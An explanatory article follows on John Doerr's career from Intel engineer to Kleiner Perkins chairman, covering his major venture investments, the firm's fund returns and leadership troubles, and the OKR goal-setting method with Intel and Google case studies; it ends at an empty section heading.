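# John Doerr's career, from Intel engineer to Kleiner Perkins chairman

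## How did Doerr go from engineering to venture capital?

John Doerr (born 1951) is an American engineer and investor. He designed memory devices, wrote test programs for microprocessors and sold chips out of Chicago before joining Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, in 1980. He backed Amazon and Google there and is now the firm's chairman.

### How a venture firm makes its money

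A venture capital firm pools money from outside investors, called limited partners, and buys stakes in young companies. The limited partners are mostly institutions. Warner (1998) reported in Fortune that Kleiner Perkins's included the endowments of Harvard, Stanford and MIT, along with the Ford Foundation. They commit money to a fund that typically runs for ten years. The firm's general partners choose the companies, often sit on their boards and help them hire. The firm gets its money out when a bigger company buys one of these companies, or when one first sells its shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO).

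The firm collects an annual fee for this work, which at Kleiner Perkins is 2% of the fund, plus a share of the profit. In the 1990s, other firms took 20% or 25% of the profit, while Kleiner Perkins took 30%. Warner estimated that this share came to $210 million or more for its partners over 1996 and 1997, compared with roughly $482 million for the limited partners.

Most start-ups disappoint, so a venture fund's profit depends on a few of them. For example, a $100 million fund might put $5 million into each of twenty companies. If twelve fail outright, seven return twice the money and one returns twenty times the money, the fund gets back $170 million, $100 million of it from that one company. Its profit is $70 million before fees. If that company failed too, the fund would lose $30 million. Investors put up with so many failures because a stake can never lose more than the firm paid for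 it, while its gain has no limit.

Kleiner Perkins was nonetheless selective. Peltz (1996), in a profile of Doerr for Institutional Investor, reported that the firm looked at some 2,000 business plans a year, considered 200 seriously and funded 20 to 25. Even the companies that went public had mixed results. Warner counted 79 that Kleiner Perkins took public between 1990 and 1997 and that were still independent. An investor who bought each stock after its first day of trading would have lost money on 55 of them and done worse overall than with a NASDAQ index fund. The firm still did very well, because it had bought in early, at perhaps a third or a quarter of the IPO price.

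### Rice, Monsanto and Harvard

Doerr grew up in St. Louis, the eldest of five children. His father was a mechanical engineer who sold air tools and later bought a small pump company. Doerr earned bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering at Rice University in Houston, finishing in 1973. At Rice, he and two friends started a company that wrote graphics software for Burroughs, a computer maker that competed with IBM. One of the partners later bought him out.

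He also worked as a design engineer at Monsanto, the St. Louis chemical company, and shares two patents on magnetic bubble memory, from 1975 and 1978. Bubble memory stores data in a thin magnetic film as bubbles, tiny spots magnetized in the opposite direction to their surroundings. A bubble at a given place means 1, and no bubble means 0. A rotating magnetic field moves the bubbles past a sensor along tracks, or circuits, on the film. The patents cover circuits of this kind. Bubble memory kept its contents with the power off and had no moving parts, and in the 1970s several large companies hoped it would replace disks. Cheaper disks and memory chips overtook it in the 1980s.

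Doerr next went to Harvard Business School, but sources, including his own accounts, disagree on whether he came to Silicon Valley and joined Intel in 1974 or 1975. The California Museum's *John Doerr*, a biography from his 2010 induction into the state's hall of fame, gives 1974 as the year he joined Intel and 1976 as the year he completed his MBA. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *John Doerr* also gives 1974 for Intel. In *John Doerr NVCA lifetime achievement award acceptance speech*, Doerr (2019) told venture capitalists that he came to Silicon Valley in 1974 with $50 and no job, and he also recalled 1974 in *The Coach*, an account from about 1996. But in *The Father of OKRs*, a chapter of his book *Measure What Matters*, Doerr (2018) describes arriving in the summer of 1975, between terms at Harvard, and getting an internship at Intel.

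The book's date of 1975 is very probably right. Harvard's MBA takes two years, so a student who graduated in 1976 had only one summer between them, in 1975. Doerr also remembers being a twenty-four-year-old intern, and he turned 24 in June 1975. Even the 2019 speech fits, since in it he left Intel "five years later", and he left in 1980. In 1974 Intel released the chip he worked on, and the biographies tend to mention the chip and his arrival together, which may explain the earlier date. He started full time in 1976. Peltz's date for the Harvard degree, 1975, also looks like a mistake.

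### Intel and Andy Grove

Doerr wanted to start a company with friends and thought a venture firm would teach him how, but every firm he approached for a summer job turned him down. One of them suggested Intel, a chip maker it had funded. He also wanted to be in the area because Ann Howland, a former girlfriend from Rice, worked somewhere in Silicon Valley. She turned out to be at Intel, down the corridor from his new desk, and they married in 1978.

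The 8080, an 8-bit microprocessor, was the product that mattered to Doerr. It put a computer's central processor on a single chip and handled data eight binary digits at a time. Intel's customers were mostly other manufacturers, who built the chip into their own equipment. Doerr later sold to makers of dialysis machines and traffic-light controllers. Such customers wanted evidence to help them choose between the 8080 and rivals like Motorola's 6800. Bill Davidow, who ran Intel's microcomputer division, took an interest in Doerr because he could write benchmarks, programs that measure how fast a chip completes a given task.

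His summer job therefore already included sales work. His assignment was to write five benchmarks, build a demonstration, prepare training material for the sales staff and call on three customers to check that the material worked. Andy Grove, the executive vice president who ran Intel's operations, heard that an intern knew the 8080 better than anyone and took him to Paris, London and Munich. They trained the European sales force and won two accounts.

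Grove taught new employees himself. He contrasted Intel with Fairchild, the chip company where he had worked before, which he said hired and promoted people for their expertise and cared much less whether they turned it into results. At Intel, he told them, "It almost doesn't matter what you know." Intel valued what people could get done with the knowledge they had or could pick up. Doerr found this thrilling and nearly dropped out of Harvard to stay at Intel. Half a century later, in the podcast interview *Tech, AI, and Building a Healthcare System Worthy of Us All* (2026), he still cited Grove for the view that ideas are easy and execution is everything. Doerr's book is about the system of written goals that Grove used to put this lesson into practice.

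Doerr compromised by returning to Massachusetts to finish at Harvard while working part time on Intel's account with Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. After graduating, he spent eighteen months as a product manager. While in that job, he took Grove to the first West Coast Computer Faire, where a former Intel executive was showing the Apple II. Doerr argued that Intel should build a personal computer, since it already had the chip and the software. Grove looked round the stalls and decided that personal computers were a business for hobbyists.

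Jim Lally, Doerr's mentor and by then head of systems marketing, prompted his move into sales by telling him that a future general manager had to go into the field, get rejected and learn to meet a quota. Doerr chose Chicago in 1978 and beat his first-year quota of $1 million, helped by having written the benchmarks himself. Bruce Ravenel, a designer of Intel's later 8086 chip, told Peltz that Doerr became one of the company's top systems salesmen and that he had wanted a career like his father's. Doerr has called the sales job the best he ever had. After Chicago, he returned to headquarters in Santa Clara as a marketing manager with a small team.

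When Doerr decided to leave Intel for venture capital in 1980, Grove, by then the company's president, offered him a software division that did not yet exist. Grove dismissed venture capital, telling Doerr, "that's not a real job. It's like being a real estate agent."

### Why Kleiner Perkins wanted him

Eugene Kleiner, a co-founder of Fairchild, and Tom Perkins, who came from Hewlett-Packard, had started the firm in 1972. Doerr got in through Brook Byers, a younger partner who had earlier advised him to get a job at a technology company. They talked while running laps of Stanford's track, about ten miles by Byers's count. Peltz dates the run to 1980, while Doerr said in his speech that it took place during his first, failed attempt to enter venture capital.

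The firm's hiring rule suggests that it valued Doerr's experience in industry. Warner found in 1998 that none of the partners had a background in finance and that each had to have run a company or worked near the top of a large one. Doerr was too junior in 1980 to meet that standard, but he knew microprocessors, which he described in *The Coach* as the common denominator of the fast-growing new companies of the early 1980s. He could judge the engineering in business plans based on them, and he had spent years persuading sceptical customers to buy them, which is much of what a start-up has to do. He joined as an associate, whose job was to find and screen deals, on condition that the firm would back him if he wanted to start his own company.

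Doerr used that condition almost at once. At a conference on large-scale chip design in 1980, he met Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and arranged a lunch with Perkins, who immediately agreed to fund a company. Doerr co-founded Silicon Compilers with Mead and two of Mead's former students, Ed Cheng and David Johannsen. He held a small stake and was its first chief executive, giving it about half his time for two years.

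Laying out a chip had been slow work for a few specialists. In the Computer History Museum's *Carver Mead Oral History* (2009), Mead called them "wizards", people with a deep knowledge of transistor physics and the manufacturing process. A silicon compiler automated much of this work. The engineer described what the chip should do, and the software generated the layout, including the patterns on the masks that a factory uses to print the circuit. The name comes from the compilers that turn a programmer's code into machine instructions. Peltz credits Mead with writing the software, but Mead credited Johannsen with the central role in silicon compilation.

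The company won Digital Equipment as a customer. Warner reports that Doerr co-founded a chip company "that he sold for $125 million". This must be Silicon Compilers, though Doerr had stopped running it by 1983 and the sale was not his alone. In *Silicon Destiny*, Rob Walker, a founder of the chip company LSI Logic, recounts an interview in which Mead said he was disappointed with how the idea fared commercially. In 1982 Kleiner Perkins raised a $150 million fund, enormous for the time, and asked Doerr to come back full time. He returned in 1983 as a general partner.

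### Sun and Compaq

Two of the best investments of his first decade date from 1982, when Silicon Compilers was still taking half his week.

Doerr had heard that Andy Bechtolsheim, a Stanford graduate student, was designing a workstation, a powerful desktop computer for engineers. It ran the Unix operating system, and its open design let it exchange data with other makers' machines. In February 1982, Bechtolsheim, Vinod Khosla and Scott McNealy founded Sun Microsystems to sell it, and Bill Joy, a Unix programmer from Berkeley, joined them. Kleiner Perkins invested $1.7 million that November, according to Kleiner Perkins' *Sun Microsystems*, and Doerr took a seat on the board. Sun had already sold $8 million worth of machines in its first two quarters. It went public in 1986, and Oracle agreed to buy it in 2009 for $7.4 billion, after years of falling hardware sales. The firm's history of the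 deal does not include its return on the investment.

Doerr also worked at Sun for six months in 1989. According to the firm's history, he managed the desktop division and developed SPARC, Sun's own microprocessor. Warner says he worked on a workstation project "that never flew". Sun had been selling SPARC machines since 1987, so he can only have worked on later ones, and Warner's less flattering account is easier to believe.

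His part in Compaq was smaller. Three engineers from Texas Instruments founded the company in 1982 to build a portable computer that could run any software written for the IBM PC. A 1983 article at Tech Insider recounts that another venture firm, Sevin Rosen, put up $20,000 for a prototype that January. Sevin Rosen then invited Kleiner Perkins to invest alongside it. Kleiner Perkins' *Compaq Computer Corporation* (2020) describes Doerr as the partner who loved the idea, having worked on a portable computer at Intel. But Perkins sat on Compaq's board. SiliconANGLE (2012) puts the first round at $1.5 million and the total from all venture investors at $25 million; Kleiner Perkins' share of that is unclear.

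Compaq sold only through dealers, and Kleiner Perkins helped it recruit Sparky Sparks, a former IBM manager who knew them. Doerr also brought in Businessland, a chain of computer shops that the firm had funded too. Compaq sold 53,000 machines for $111 million in its first full year and raised $67 million in its 1983 IPO.

### GO, the pen computer that failed

In 1987 Jerry Kaplan, a software developer at Lotus, shared a flight with its chairman, Mitchell Kapor, who was carrying a 27-pound Compaq. They concluded that people needed a computer they could write on with a pen. Kapor introduced Kaplan to Kleiner Perkins. Kaplan had no machine to show, so he threw his leather portfolio on the table to stand in for one. Doerr led the financing of the new company, GO Corporation, which spent about $75 million from Kleiner Perkins, IBM, the insurer State Farm and others, according to the journal Pen-Based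 Computing.

GO spent nearly four years on PenPoint, an operating system that it designed around the pen and released to manufacturers in 1991. That year it also spun off a company called EO to build the hardware. EO's two tablets went on sale in April 1993 and sold fewer than 10,000 between them. AT&T, which had taken control of both companies, closed them in 1994. (The Los Angeles Times' *Penning a Tale on Pen PC and ‘Other Walking Dead’* (1995) puts GO's collapse in 1992, but that is before the tablets had even reached the shops.)

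Kaplan blamed the timing, telling the newspaper that the device worked but GO was early. He also blamed Microsoft, which treated the pen as an accessory to an ordinary PC and showed its own pen software minutes after GO's demonstration at a 1991 industry conference. Kaplan was surprised to see so many of GO's concepts in Microsoft's software, but he did not call it theft. GO's corporate backers, AT&T and IBM, made things harder because they held conflicting rights, according to the Kirkus review of Kaplan's book about the company.

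Kaplan's defence is weakest on the product itself. The Computer History Museum faults both EO's tablet and Apple's Newton for poor handwriting recognition and high prices. The first generation of pen computers failed outside a few specialised markets, at a cost of about $1 billion. Because so many companies failed at once, the state of the technology probably explains GO's failure better than its management or Microsoft's tactics do. Doerr was unapologetic about this sort of loss. He told Peltz in 1996 that it is no mistake for a venture capitalist to bet on a technology that does not work, and that "technology risk is much better than market risk."

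Kaplan called Doerr's involvement in GO "breathtaking" and more than any entrepreneur could expect, but added that his energy was tiring for anyone headed in a different direction. Doerr stayed connected to people from GO. Bill Campbell, its former chief executive, reviewed business plans at Kleiner Perkins until 1994, when Doerr persuaded both him and the software company Intuit that he should join it. Mike Homer, who had run GO's marketing, went on to run marketing at Netscape.

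## Which investments made his name, and what does he do as chairman?

Homer's new employer, the browser maker Netscape, was the first of three investments that made Doerr famous. Kleiner Perkins backed it in 1994, Amazon in 1996 and Google in 1999, and Doerr joined the board each time. Popular accounts value these stakes at different dates, which makes them hard to compare, so the table values the firm's shares at each company's IPO price. The shareholdings come from the IPO filings by Netscape and Amazon and, for Google, from the SEC's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*. (The SEC is the US securities regulator.)

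| Company | Amount invested | Stake just before the IPO | Value at the IPO price | Return multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape | $4.95 million | 16.3% | $123 million | 25 |
| Amazon | $8 million | 16.3% | $61 million | 8 |
| Google | about $12.5 million | 9.4% | $2.0 billion | about 160 |

### Netscape

Jim Clark, the chairman of Silicon Graphics, had admired Doerr's work on the board of Sun, a fierce competitor. In 1994 Clark started a company with Marc Andreessen, who had co-written the Mosaic web browser at the University of Illinois, and took the idea to Doerr.

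*How the Kleiner Perkins Empire Fell* (Marinova, Fortune, 2019) reports that Kleiner Perkins paid $5 million for 25% of Netscape and had a return of $400 million when the company went public. The 25% is about right for the autumn of 1994, judging by the shares Netscape had issued by then. Netscape later issued more shares to a new chief executive, Adobe and five media companies, and Kleiner Perkins's stake fell to 16.3%.

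The $400 million figure is too high for the IPO. Netscape priced its shares at $28 on August 9, 1995, and they closed that day at $58.25, according to The 1995 Blog's *The Netscape moment, 21 years on* (2016). At that closing price, the firm's 4.4 million shares were worth $256 million. They would have been worth $400 million at about $91 a share, and the stock had passed that price by November, when The Spokesman-Review's *Netscape Founder Hits Jackpot* reported a close of $110.50. But existing shareholders had agreed not to sell for 180 days after the IPO, so these were paper gains.

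In *Netscape*, Kleiner Perkins describes working closely with Clark to build the management team. The recruits included Jim Barksdale, the former head of AT&T's wireless business, who became chief executive. Doerr also sat on the board committee that set executives' pay. Microsoft's Internet Explorer later took Netscape's market, and AOL bought the company in 1998.

### Amazon

Bill Campbell, the former head of GO, put Doerr in touch with Leslie Koch, Amazon's marketing chief. At a meeting in a Palo Alto restaurant, Koch mentioned that the company was raising money. Two days later Doerr met Jeff Bezos in Seattle.

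Kleiner Perkins' *Jeff Bezos* credits Doerr with recruiting Joy Covey as Amazon's chief financial officer, and the firm with helping to hire Dave Risher from Microsoft and Rick Dalzell from Walmart. The account promotes the firm's services, but the dates are consistent with it. Doerr became an Amazon director in June 1996, Covey joined that December and Risher the following February. Scott Cook, the co-founder of Intuit, where Doerr was also a director, joined Amazon's board between those two hires.

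Amazon (1997) sold its first public shares at $18, which made Kleiner Perkins's stake worth about 8 times its investment on paper, a multiple well below Netscape's. Yet the firm told Garfinkle (2026), for *Silicon Valley legend Kleiner Perkins was written off*, that Amazon is among its best returns ever, so most of the gain must have come after the IPO. Doerr stayed on the board until 2010. International Business Times' *John Doerr to leave Amazon board* reported that he left after 14 years to spend more time on new ventures.

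### Google

Andy Bechtolsheim of Sun introduced Larry Page and Sergey Brin to Kleiner Perkins in 1999. They had a better search algorithm but no business model, and the firm counted 17 search engines ahead of them. They brought 17 pages of slides, two of which had numbers. Kleiner Perkins' *Google* recounts that Doerr asked how big the company could get and they answered $10 billion. He thought they meant market value, but they meant annual revenue. The firm invested, writing the largest cheque in its history.

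Sources put that cheque at $11.8 million, $12 million or $12.5 million, for about 12% of the company. The highest figure is probably right. Google's corporate history puts the combined investment of Kleiner Perkins and its rival Sequoia Capital at $25 million, and the two firms held the same number of shares at the IPO, so they very likely paid half each. Paying $12.5 million for 12% valued Google at about $104 million. In May 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, was worth $3.89 trillion, about 37,000 times as much.

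Kleiner Perkins earned much less than that multiple. Some of the difference came from dilution. When a company issues new shares to staff or later investors, each existing share represents a smaller percentage of the company. Eric Schmidt, whom Google hired as chief executive in 2001, held 14.8 million shares by 2004, or 5.8% of the total. By then, Kleiner Perkins's stake had fallen from about 12% to 9.4%. At the IPO price of $85, Google's existing shares were worth $21.6 billion, about 207 times the 1999 valuation. Kleiner Perkins's stake was worth $2.03 billion, about 162 times what the firm had paid.

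The bigger reason is that a venture fund does not hold shares for decades. After an IPO it usually sells them or passes them on to its limited partners, who decide when to sell. Google's Class B shares carried ten votes each and normally lost the extra votes when they changed hands, but its filing let large partnerships distribute theirs to their partners with the votes intact. Doerr's SEC filing (2005), which almost certainly concerns Google, shows funds run by Kleiner Perkins converting Class B shares into Class A shares that February. If the firm had kept its 9.4% with no further dilution, the stake would have been worth about $366 billion in May 2026. Kleiner Perkins calls its actual returns "impressive" and gives no figure.

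Doerr probably did more for Google than for the other two companies. Page and Brin were not sure they wanted a chief executive, so he sent them to talk to Scott Cook, Bill Gates, Andy Grove and Steve Jobs. They then ran a search and chose Schmidt, whom Doerr knew from Sun. Kleiner Perkins also helped hire Wayne Rosing to run engineering and Jonathan Rosenberg to run products, and Doerr brought in OKRs and Campbell, who was by then an executive coach. No one can know how Google would have done without this help, but given the founders' doubts, the introductions look like a real contribution.

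### Segway, Facebook and Tesla

Doerr's best-known failure, Segway, came soon afterwards. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, unveiled the two-wheeled, self-balancing scooter in December 2001. Kleiner Perkins invested in the company, and Doerr predicted that it would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any company before it. Segway sold about 140,000 scooters before ending production in 2020, which would be about $700 million in sales at the launch price of roughly $5,000.

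The scooter worked, unlike GO's handwriting recognition, but few people wanted one at that price. It was a large bet on the market, which Doerr had told Peltz he liked less than betting on technology.

Missing a winner can cost a venture firm more than backing a failure. Facebook is the clearest example. Accel Partners backed it early, while Kleiner Perkins bought in years later, through a fund for more mature companies, after much of the growth had happened. Kleiner Perkins also turned down Tesla and backed a rival electric carmaker, Fisker, which went bankrupt in 2013.

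In 2010 Kleiner Perkins raised its first "growth" fund and began investing late, at higher valuations, in companies that other firms had discovered. Doerr persuaded the Wall Street analyst Mary Meeker to run the strategy in 2011, and the firm continued it after he was no longer in charge. Marinova reports that the firm twice declined to invest in Robinhood, a share-trading app, at valuations of $61 million and $250 million. It invested in 2018, at $5.6 billion.

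### How the funds did

Individual deals are a poor guide to how the limited partners fared, because their returns also include the investments that lost money. Marinova reports that one of the firm's mid-1990s funds returned $32 for every dollar invested. The fund it raised in 2010 had doubled its money by 2019, while a Benchmark Capital fund of similar age had returned 25 times its money, thanks to Uber and Snapchat.

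The fall from 32 to 2 overstates the firm's decline, because the 1990s fund benefited from the internet boom. Doerr also wasn't responsible for all of the firm's success in those years. His partner Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun, put $3 million into Juniper Networks, which makes internet equipment. Garfinkle reports that the investment returned $7 billion, more than 2,000 times the original amount.

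Benchmark is a fairer comparison because it was investing in the same years, though its fund was outstanding. The 2010 fund did badly even by ordinary standards. Doubling money over nine years is a return of about 8% a year, which is little reward for tying it up in risky start-ups. Meeker's growth fund, which was supposed to be safer and so earn less, had grown to 2.4 times the money invested by late 2018.

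### Ellen Pao's lawsuit

Ellen Pao, a junior partner who had been Doerr's chief of staff for several years, sued Kleiner Perkins for gender discrimination in May 2012. By the trial in early 2015, she was seeking $16 million. One of her complaints was that a board seat at a company about to go public had gone to Randy Komisar, a senior male partner. She said that when she objected, Doerr told her Komisar "needed a win".

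Doerr did not deny it when he testified that March. He told the court, "Everybody needed a win," and then, "I could use some wins" (Lashinsky, 2015, *Why John Doerr could use some wins*, Fortune). The remark offers a reason other than gender for giving Komisar the seat, though an odd one for choosing a director.

The jury found for the firm in Pao's discrimination case later that month. Fortune reported that she appealed against an order to pay the firm's trial costs, then gave up the case in September. The testimony had still damaged the firm. Lashinsky described confusing titles, partners who constantly bickered and staff who kept leaving.

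Lashinsky also argued that Doerr had made all his great investments by 1999, the year he created the chief of staff job and began to build a personal team. He thought that venture investing rewards focusing on a few companies, and that Doerr had divided his attention among politics, policy and running the firm. The timing offers some support for this view, but the dot-com crash began in 2000 and hurt nearly every venture investor. DoorDash, the food delivery company, may be the best counterexample. Kleiner Perkins lists it in its profile of Doerr as an early-stage investment from 2015, the year Lashinsky was writing, and it has since gone public.

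### Finding a successor

Marinova's 2019 article criticizes Doerr's management more broadly. Kleiner Perkins hired famous people with no investing experience, such as former vice president Al Gore, while its younger investors left without getting a chance to lead. Khosla, the closest Doerr had to an equal, left in 2004 to start his own firm. Steve Anderson left Kleiner Perkins after four years and became the first investor in Instagram. A former colleague blamed Doerr's "superhero fixation," his desire for a successor who was already a star.

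Doerr spent years looking for a new leader for Kleiner Perkins. In 2014 he tried to buy the venture firm Social Capital to get its co-founder Chamath Palihapitiya, but the talks failed over how much control Palihapitiya would have. In 2017 Kleiner Perkins hired another Social Capital founder, Mamoon Hamid, and Doerr presented him as the new leader. Mary Meeker, whose growth fund was the most successful part of the firm, was unhappy with this. She left the following year to start her own firm and took her team with her.

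Hamid has done well since. In his first deal, he led a $25 million investment round in Figma, which makes design software. Figma went public in 2025, and Garfinkle put the return on the initial investment at roughly 90 times in January 2026, even after the share price had fallen. The firm told her that it had returned $13 billion to its limited partners since 2018, not counting Figma. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *VC firms rarely reinvent themselves. Kleiner Perkins did* that the firm announced another $3.5 billion of new money in March.

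Figma is much better evidence in Hamid's favor than the $13 billion. Garfinkle's list of the companies behind that sum includes Uber, Slack and Spotify, all of which Marinova credits to Meeker's team, and Nest, a thermostat maker that Google bought in 2014. Much of the money therefore came from investments made before Hamid arrived. The new funds show that investors trust him again, but their returns won't be known for years.

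It is also unclear how much credit Doerr deserves for the hire. Marinova names him and Ted Schlein, another senior partner, as the recruiters. In Garfinkle's later account, it was Schlein who courted Hamid over months of quiet meetings. But Doerr was part of the attraction. Hamid had applied to only one business school, Harvard, because Doerr had gone there, and he wrote his application essay about wanting to emulate Doerr's career.

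Marinova's criticism is fair for the years when Doerr ran the firm, since he had to look outside it for a leader and lost Meeker in the process. But he eventually handed over to someone good, which many founders and long-serving heads of venture firms never manage.

### What he does as chairman

Doerr became chairman in March 2016. Marinova compares the position to emeritus status, and by 2019 he was no longer actively investing the firm's funds. Hamid and Ilya Fushman, whom Hamid recruited from another venture firm, now lead Kleiner Perkins. Doerr invests through his family office, Doerr Capital, which manages the family's own money.

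Doerr still helps Hamid's team close deals, Garfinkle reported in January 2026. He attended the pitch when OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, was raising a round that the firm went on to co-lead. OpenEvidence was worth $12 billion by the time of her article. Kleiner Perkins also lists him as a director of Alphabet, more than 25 years after the Google deal.

His newest project is UCSF Health Converge, a programme for health-care AI start-ups that Doerr Capital and Kleiner Perkins are launching with the University of California, San Francisco's hospital system. Lazarus (2026) reported the plan in July in *Kleiner Perkins, John Doerr, and UCSF Health think healthcare AI has been*. Many hospitals try AI products, but only 5 to 10% of the trials lead to use across the organisation. Converge will take two or three companies a year and have them build their products inside UCSF, with its staff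 and computer systems, from the first day. Doerr told Lazarus that the country cannot train enough doctors to meet primary care needs, so AI has to let everyone on a medical team do more advanced work. The partners have not disclosed how much money they are committing, how long the programme lasts or whether UCSF will own part of the companies.

Doerr's general view of AI is even more optimistic. He told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that it is "underhyped". In *Tech, AI, and Building a Healthcare System Worthy of Us All*, a June episode of the Worthy podcast, he called it a "tsunami" bigger than the internet and said the US must keep its lead. He has a lot of money at stake. Kleiner Perkins owns stakes in the AI model developers Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and in OpenEvidence. On the podcast he also praised Tom, an AI system that the hospital group Ochsner Health hopes will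 let its primary care practices double their patient numbers in five years. Lumeris, a health-care company that Kleiner Perkins has backed since 2011, promotes a product called Tom and lists Doerr among its leaders. These interests don't make him wrong about AI, but he made a similar prediction about cleantech, which he promised would be "bigger than the internet".

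## What are objectives and key results, and do they work?

Outside venture capital, Doerr is best known for promoting objectives and key results (OKRs), the goal-setting method he learned at Intel. In *Tech, AI, and Building a Healthcare System Worthy of Us All*, he said the system was Andy Grove's idea. Doerr brought it to Google in 1999, the year he invested in the company, and published a book about it, *Measure What Matters*, in 2018. Research on goals in general supports some of his claims about OKRs, but good studies of OKRs themselves are lacking.

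### How the method works

An objective is what a team wants to achieve. Key results are measurable outcomes that show whether the team has achieved it. In *How Does Google Get Things Done?*, an extract from the book, Doerr (2018) says that objectives should be significant, concrete and ideally inspiring, and that each key result must have a deadline and an indisputable test. He recommends three to five objectives, with three to five key results each.

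People often write a key result where the objective should be. O'Reilly's *An Extremely Short History of OKRs*, a chapter of Christina Wodtke's guide to the method, lists "Double users" as a poor objective because it is a numerical target, and the team still has to say why it wants to reach it.

A clinic's objective might be to make it easy for new patients to see a doctor. Its key results for the quarter might be to cut the typical wait from 20 days to 7, to raise the share of calls that staff answer within two minutes from 50% to 90%, and to open four branches on Saturdays. At the end of the quarter, the wait is 10 days, staff answer 74% of calls in time, and three branches open on Saturdays. On the scale from 0 to 1 that Google uses, the clinic scores 0.77, 0.6 and 0.75, an average of about 0.7. It then sets new key results for the next quarter and may keep the same objective.

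Everyone in the organisation can read everyone else's OKRs, so teams can see what matters most and where they could help. At YouTube, the product manager Rick Klau and his team proposed a six-month goal of improving how users logged in. Larry Page made it a goal for all of Google and cut the deadline to three months. Other teams helped, and Klau's team shipped a week late.

Google treats about 0.7 as a good score on its most ambitious goals, because a team that always scores 1.0 has probably chosen goals it knew it could reach. Doerr says Sergey Brin sees 70% as the right balance between taking risks and getting results. A very hard goal can also force people to rethink a problem. Astro Teller, who ran Google's experimental lab, says engineers can get a car to 50 miles per gallon by retooling it a little, but to reach 500 they have to start over. But Google expects a 1.0 when a team has committed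 to something, such as a release date. The introduction to *Google's OKR Playbook*, a set of Google guidelines that Doerr's website, What Matters, reprints, advises other companies to find their own approach.

Doerr also wants companies to keep the grades separate from pay. In his 2018 TED talk, *Why the secret to success is setting the right goals*, he said that Google does not use them for bonuses or promotions because it wants people to commit to goals that stretch them. An employee whose bonus depended on scoring 1.0 would have good reason to propose easy goals. The separation can't be complete, because the managers who decide on promotions can see the grades like everyone else.

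### From Drucker to Grove to Google

Objectives and key results (OKRs) grew out of an idea that the management writer Peter Drucker set out in *The Practice of Management* (1954). He called it "management by objectives and self control", according to *Objectives and Key Results in Software Teams* (2023). Managers would agree on objectives that served the whole company and then monitor their own progress. In *The Father of OKRs*, Doerr says many companies turned this into annual targets that came down from the top, stayed private and helped decide people's pay.

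Grove's main change was to attach key results to each objective. He wanted people to be able to say at the end of the period, yes or no, whether they had achieved each result. By Doerr's account, Grove also set goals every quarter or month, made them public inside Intel, let staff propose many of their own and mostly kept them separate from pay. Doerr traces this rigour to the chip factory, where thousands of people had to get lines a millionth of a metre wide exactly right or nothing would work.

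Grove departed less from Drucker than one might assume from the new name. In a class that Intel filmed in the 1970s, he still called the system "management by objectives". He described it in *High Output Management*, published in 1983, 35 years before Doerr's book.

Doerr presented OKRs to Google's staff of about 30 in a 90-minute talk in the autumn of 1999. In his TED talk he recalled that Brin agreed to try them because Google had no other way to manage the company. Doerr said that Google's employees had written and graded OKRs every quarter since.

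### Intel's Crush campaign

Crush was Intel's campaign to rescue the 8086, its first 16-bit microprocessor, and Doerr uses it in the book to show Grove's system at work. Five of its planners recalled the campaign in the Computer History Museum's *Intel Crush Oral History Panel* (2014). By late 1979, customers choosing a chip commonly ranked the 8086 third, behind Motorola's 68000 and Zilog's Z8000. Programmers preferred the rivals, partly because the 8086 divided memory into awkward 64-kilobyte segments. Don Buckhout, a sales manager in New York, sent headquarters an eight-page telex about the business Intel was losing. Bill Davidow handed out copies at an executive meeting, and Grove told him to solve the problem.

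Davidow's group spent a week of 12-hour days on a plan. They could not change the chip, so they decided to promote its supporting chips, software tools and future models. They would also pitch to chief executives and heads of engineering, who cared more about cost and speed to market than programmers did.

They measured success in design wins, meaning decisions by customers to build a product around the chip. Someone at the meeting, probably Doerr's mentor Jim Lally, proposed a target of 1,000. The number somehow became 2,000 before it reached the sales force. Each salesperson would need roughly one design win a month, about three times the earlier rate.

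The campaign had nine programmes. Intel spent about $2 million on advertising, having never spent more than a couple of hundred thousand before. It sent engineers and executives to give seminars around the world, and only people who attended could get its catalogue of future products. Intel used its goal-setting system to spread the work to nearly every part of the company. Each programme had a weekly meeting, where people had to tell their peers whether they had done what they promised, and the executives reviewed progress every month. Intel ended up with more than 2,300 design wins.

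The close tracking probably helped, but so did a better sales pitch, ten times the advertising and a free holiday. Intel promised a trip to Tahiti to salespeople who met their quota and whose district met its own. Halfway through, it began sending brochures about Tahiti to their partners. About 98% of the sales force qualified, and the trips cost close to $2 million, around twice the budget. Jeff Katz, who coordinated the programmes, called this incentive one of the campaign's two most brilliant tactics. It broke Doerr's rule about keeping goals separate from rewards, even though the campaign is a leading example of OKRs.

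Design wins were also an imperfect measure. Intel had already won a good number for the 8086 before Crush, but they had brought in little business because customers took so long to develop 16-bit products. Counting design wins gives a small manufacturer the same weight as IBM, which chose the 8088, a cheaper version of the 8086, for its first PC.

### Google Chrome's user targets

Sundar Pichai, who later became Google's chief executive, led the team that launched the Chrome browser in 2008. His objective was to build the best browser. He considered measures such as advertising clicks but chose the number of users, reasoning that users would decide whether Chrome was any good. The later figures count people who had used Chrome in the previous seven days.

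| Year | Target | Outcome | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20 million | under 10 million | under 50% |
| 2009 | 50 million | 38 million | 76% |
| 2010 | 111 million | 111 million | 100% |

The 2008 figures come from Doerr's talk and the others from Pichai's account in the book. The two sources differ slightly. In the talk, Doerr gives 37 million for the 2009 outcome and 100 million for the 2010 target. Pichai says he proposed 100 million, Page pushed for more because that was only a tenth of the world's internet users, and they settled on 111 million. Pichai is more likely to be right about the target, since he negotiated it with Page.

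In 2010 the Chrome team made more deals with computer makers to distribute the browser, advertised it in the United States and released versions for Mac and Linux. Late in the third quarter it began showing an alert to people who had stopped using Chrome. The number of users rose from 87 million to 107 million within weeks, and reached 111 million soon afterwards.

Pichai calls 2009 a failure, although 76% is a good score by Google's standard. The bigger problem is that the user count could rise without the browser getting better. The Mac and Linux versions made Chrome more useful, but the distribution deals, the advertising and the alert mostly brought it to more people. The target clearly gave the team a goal, but it is harder to say whether it led to a better browser.

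### What the book's cases can't show

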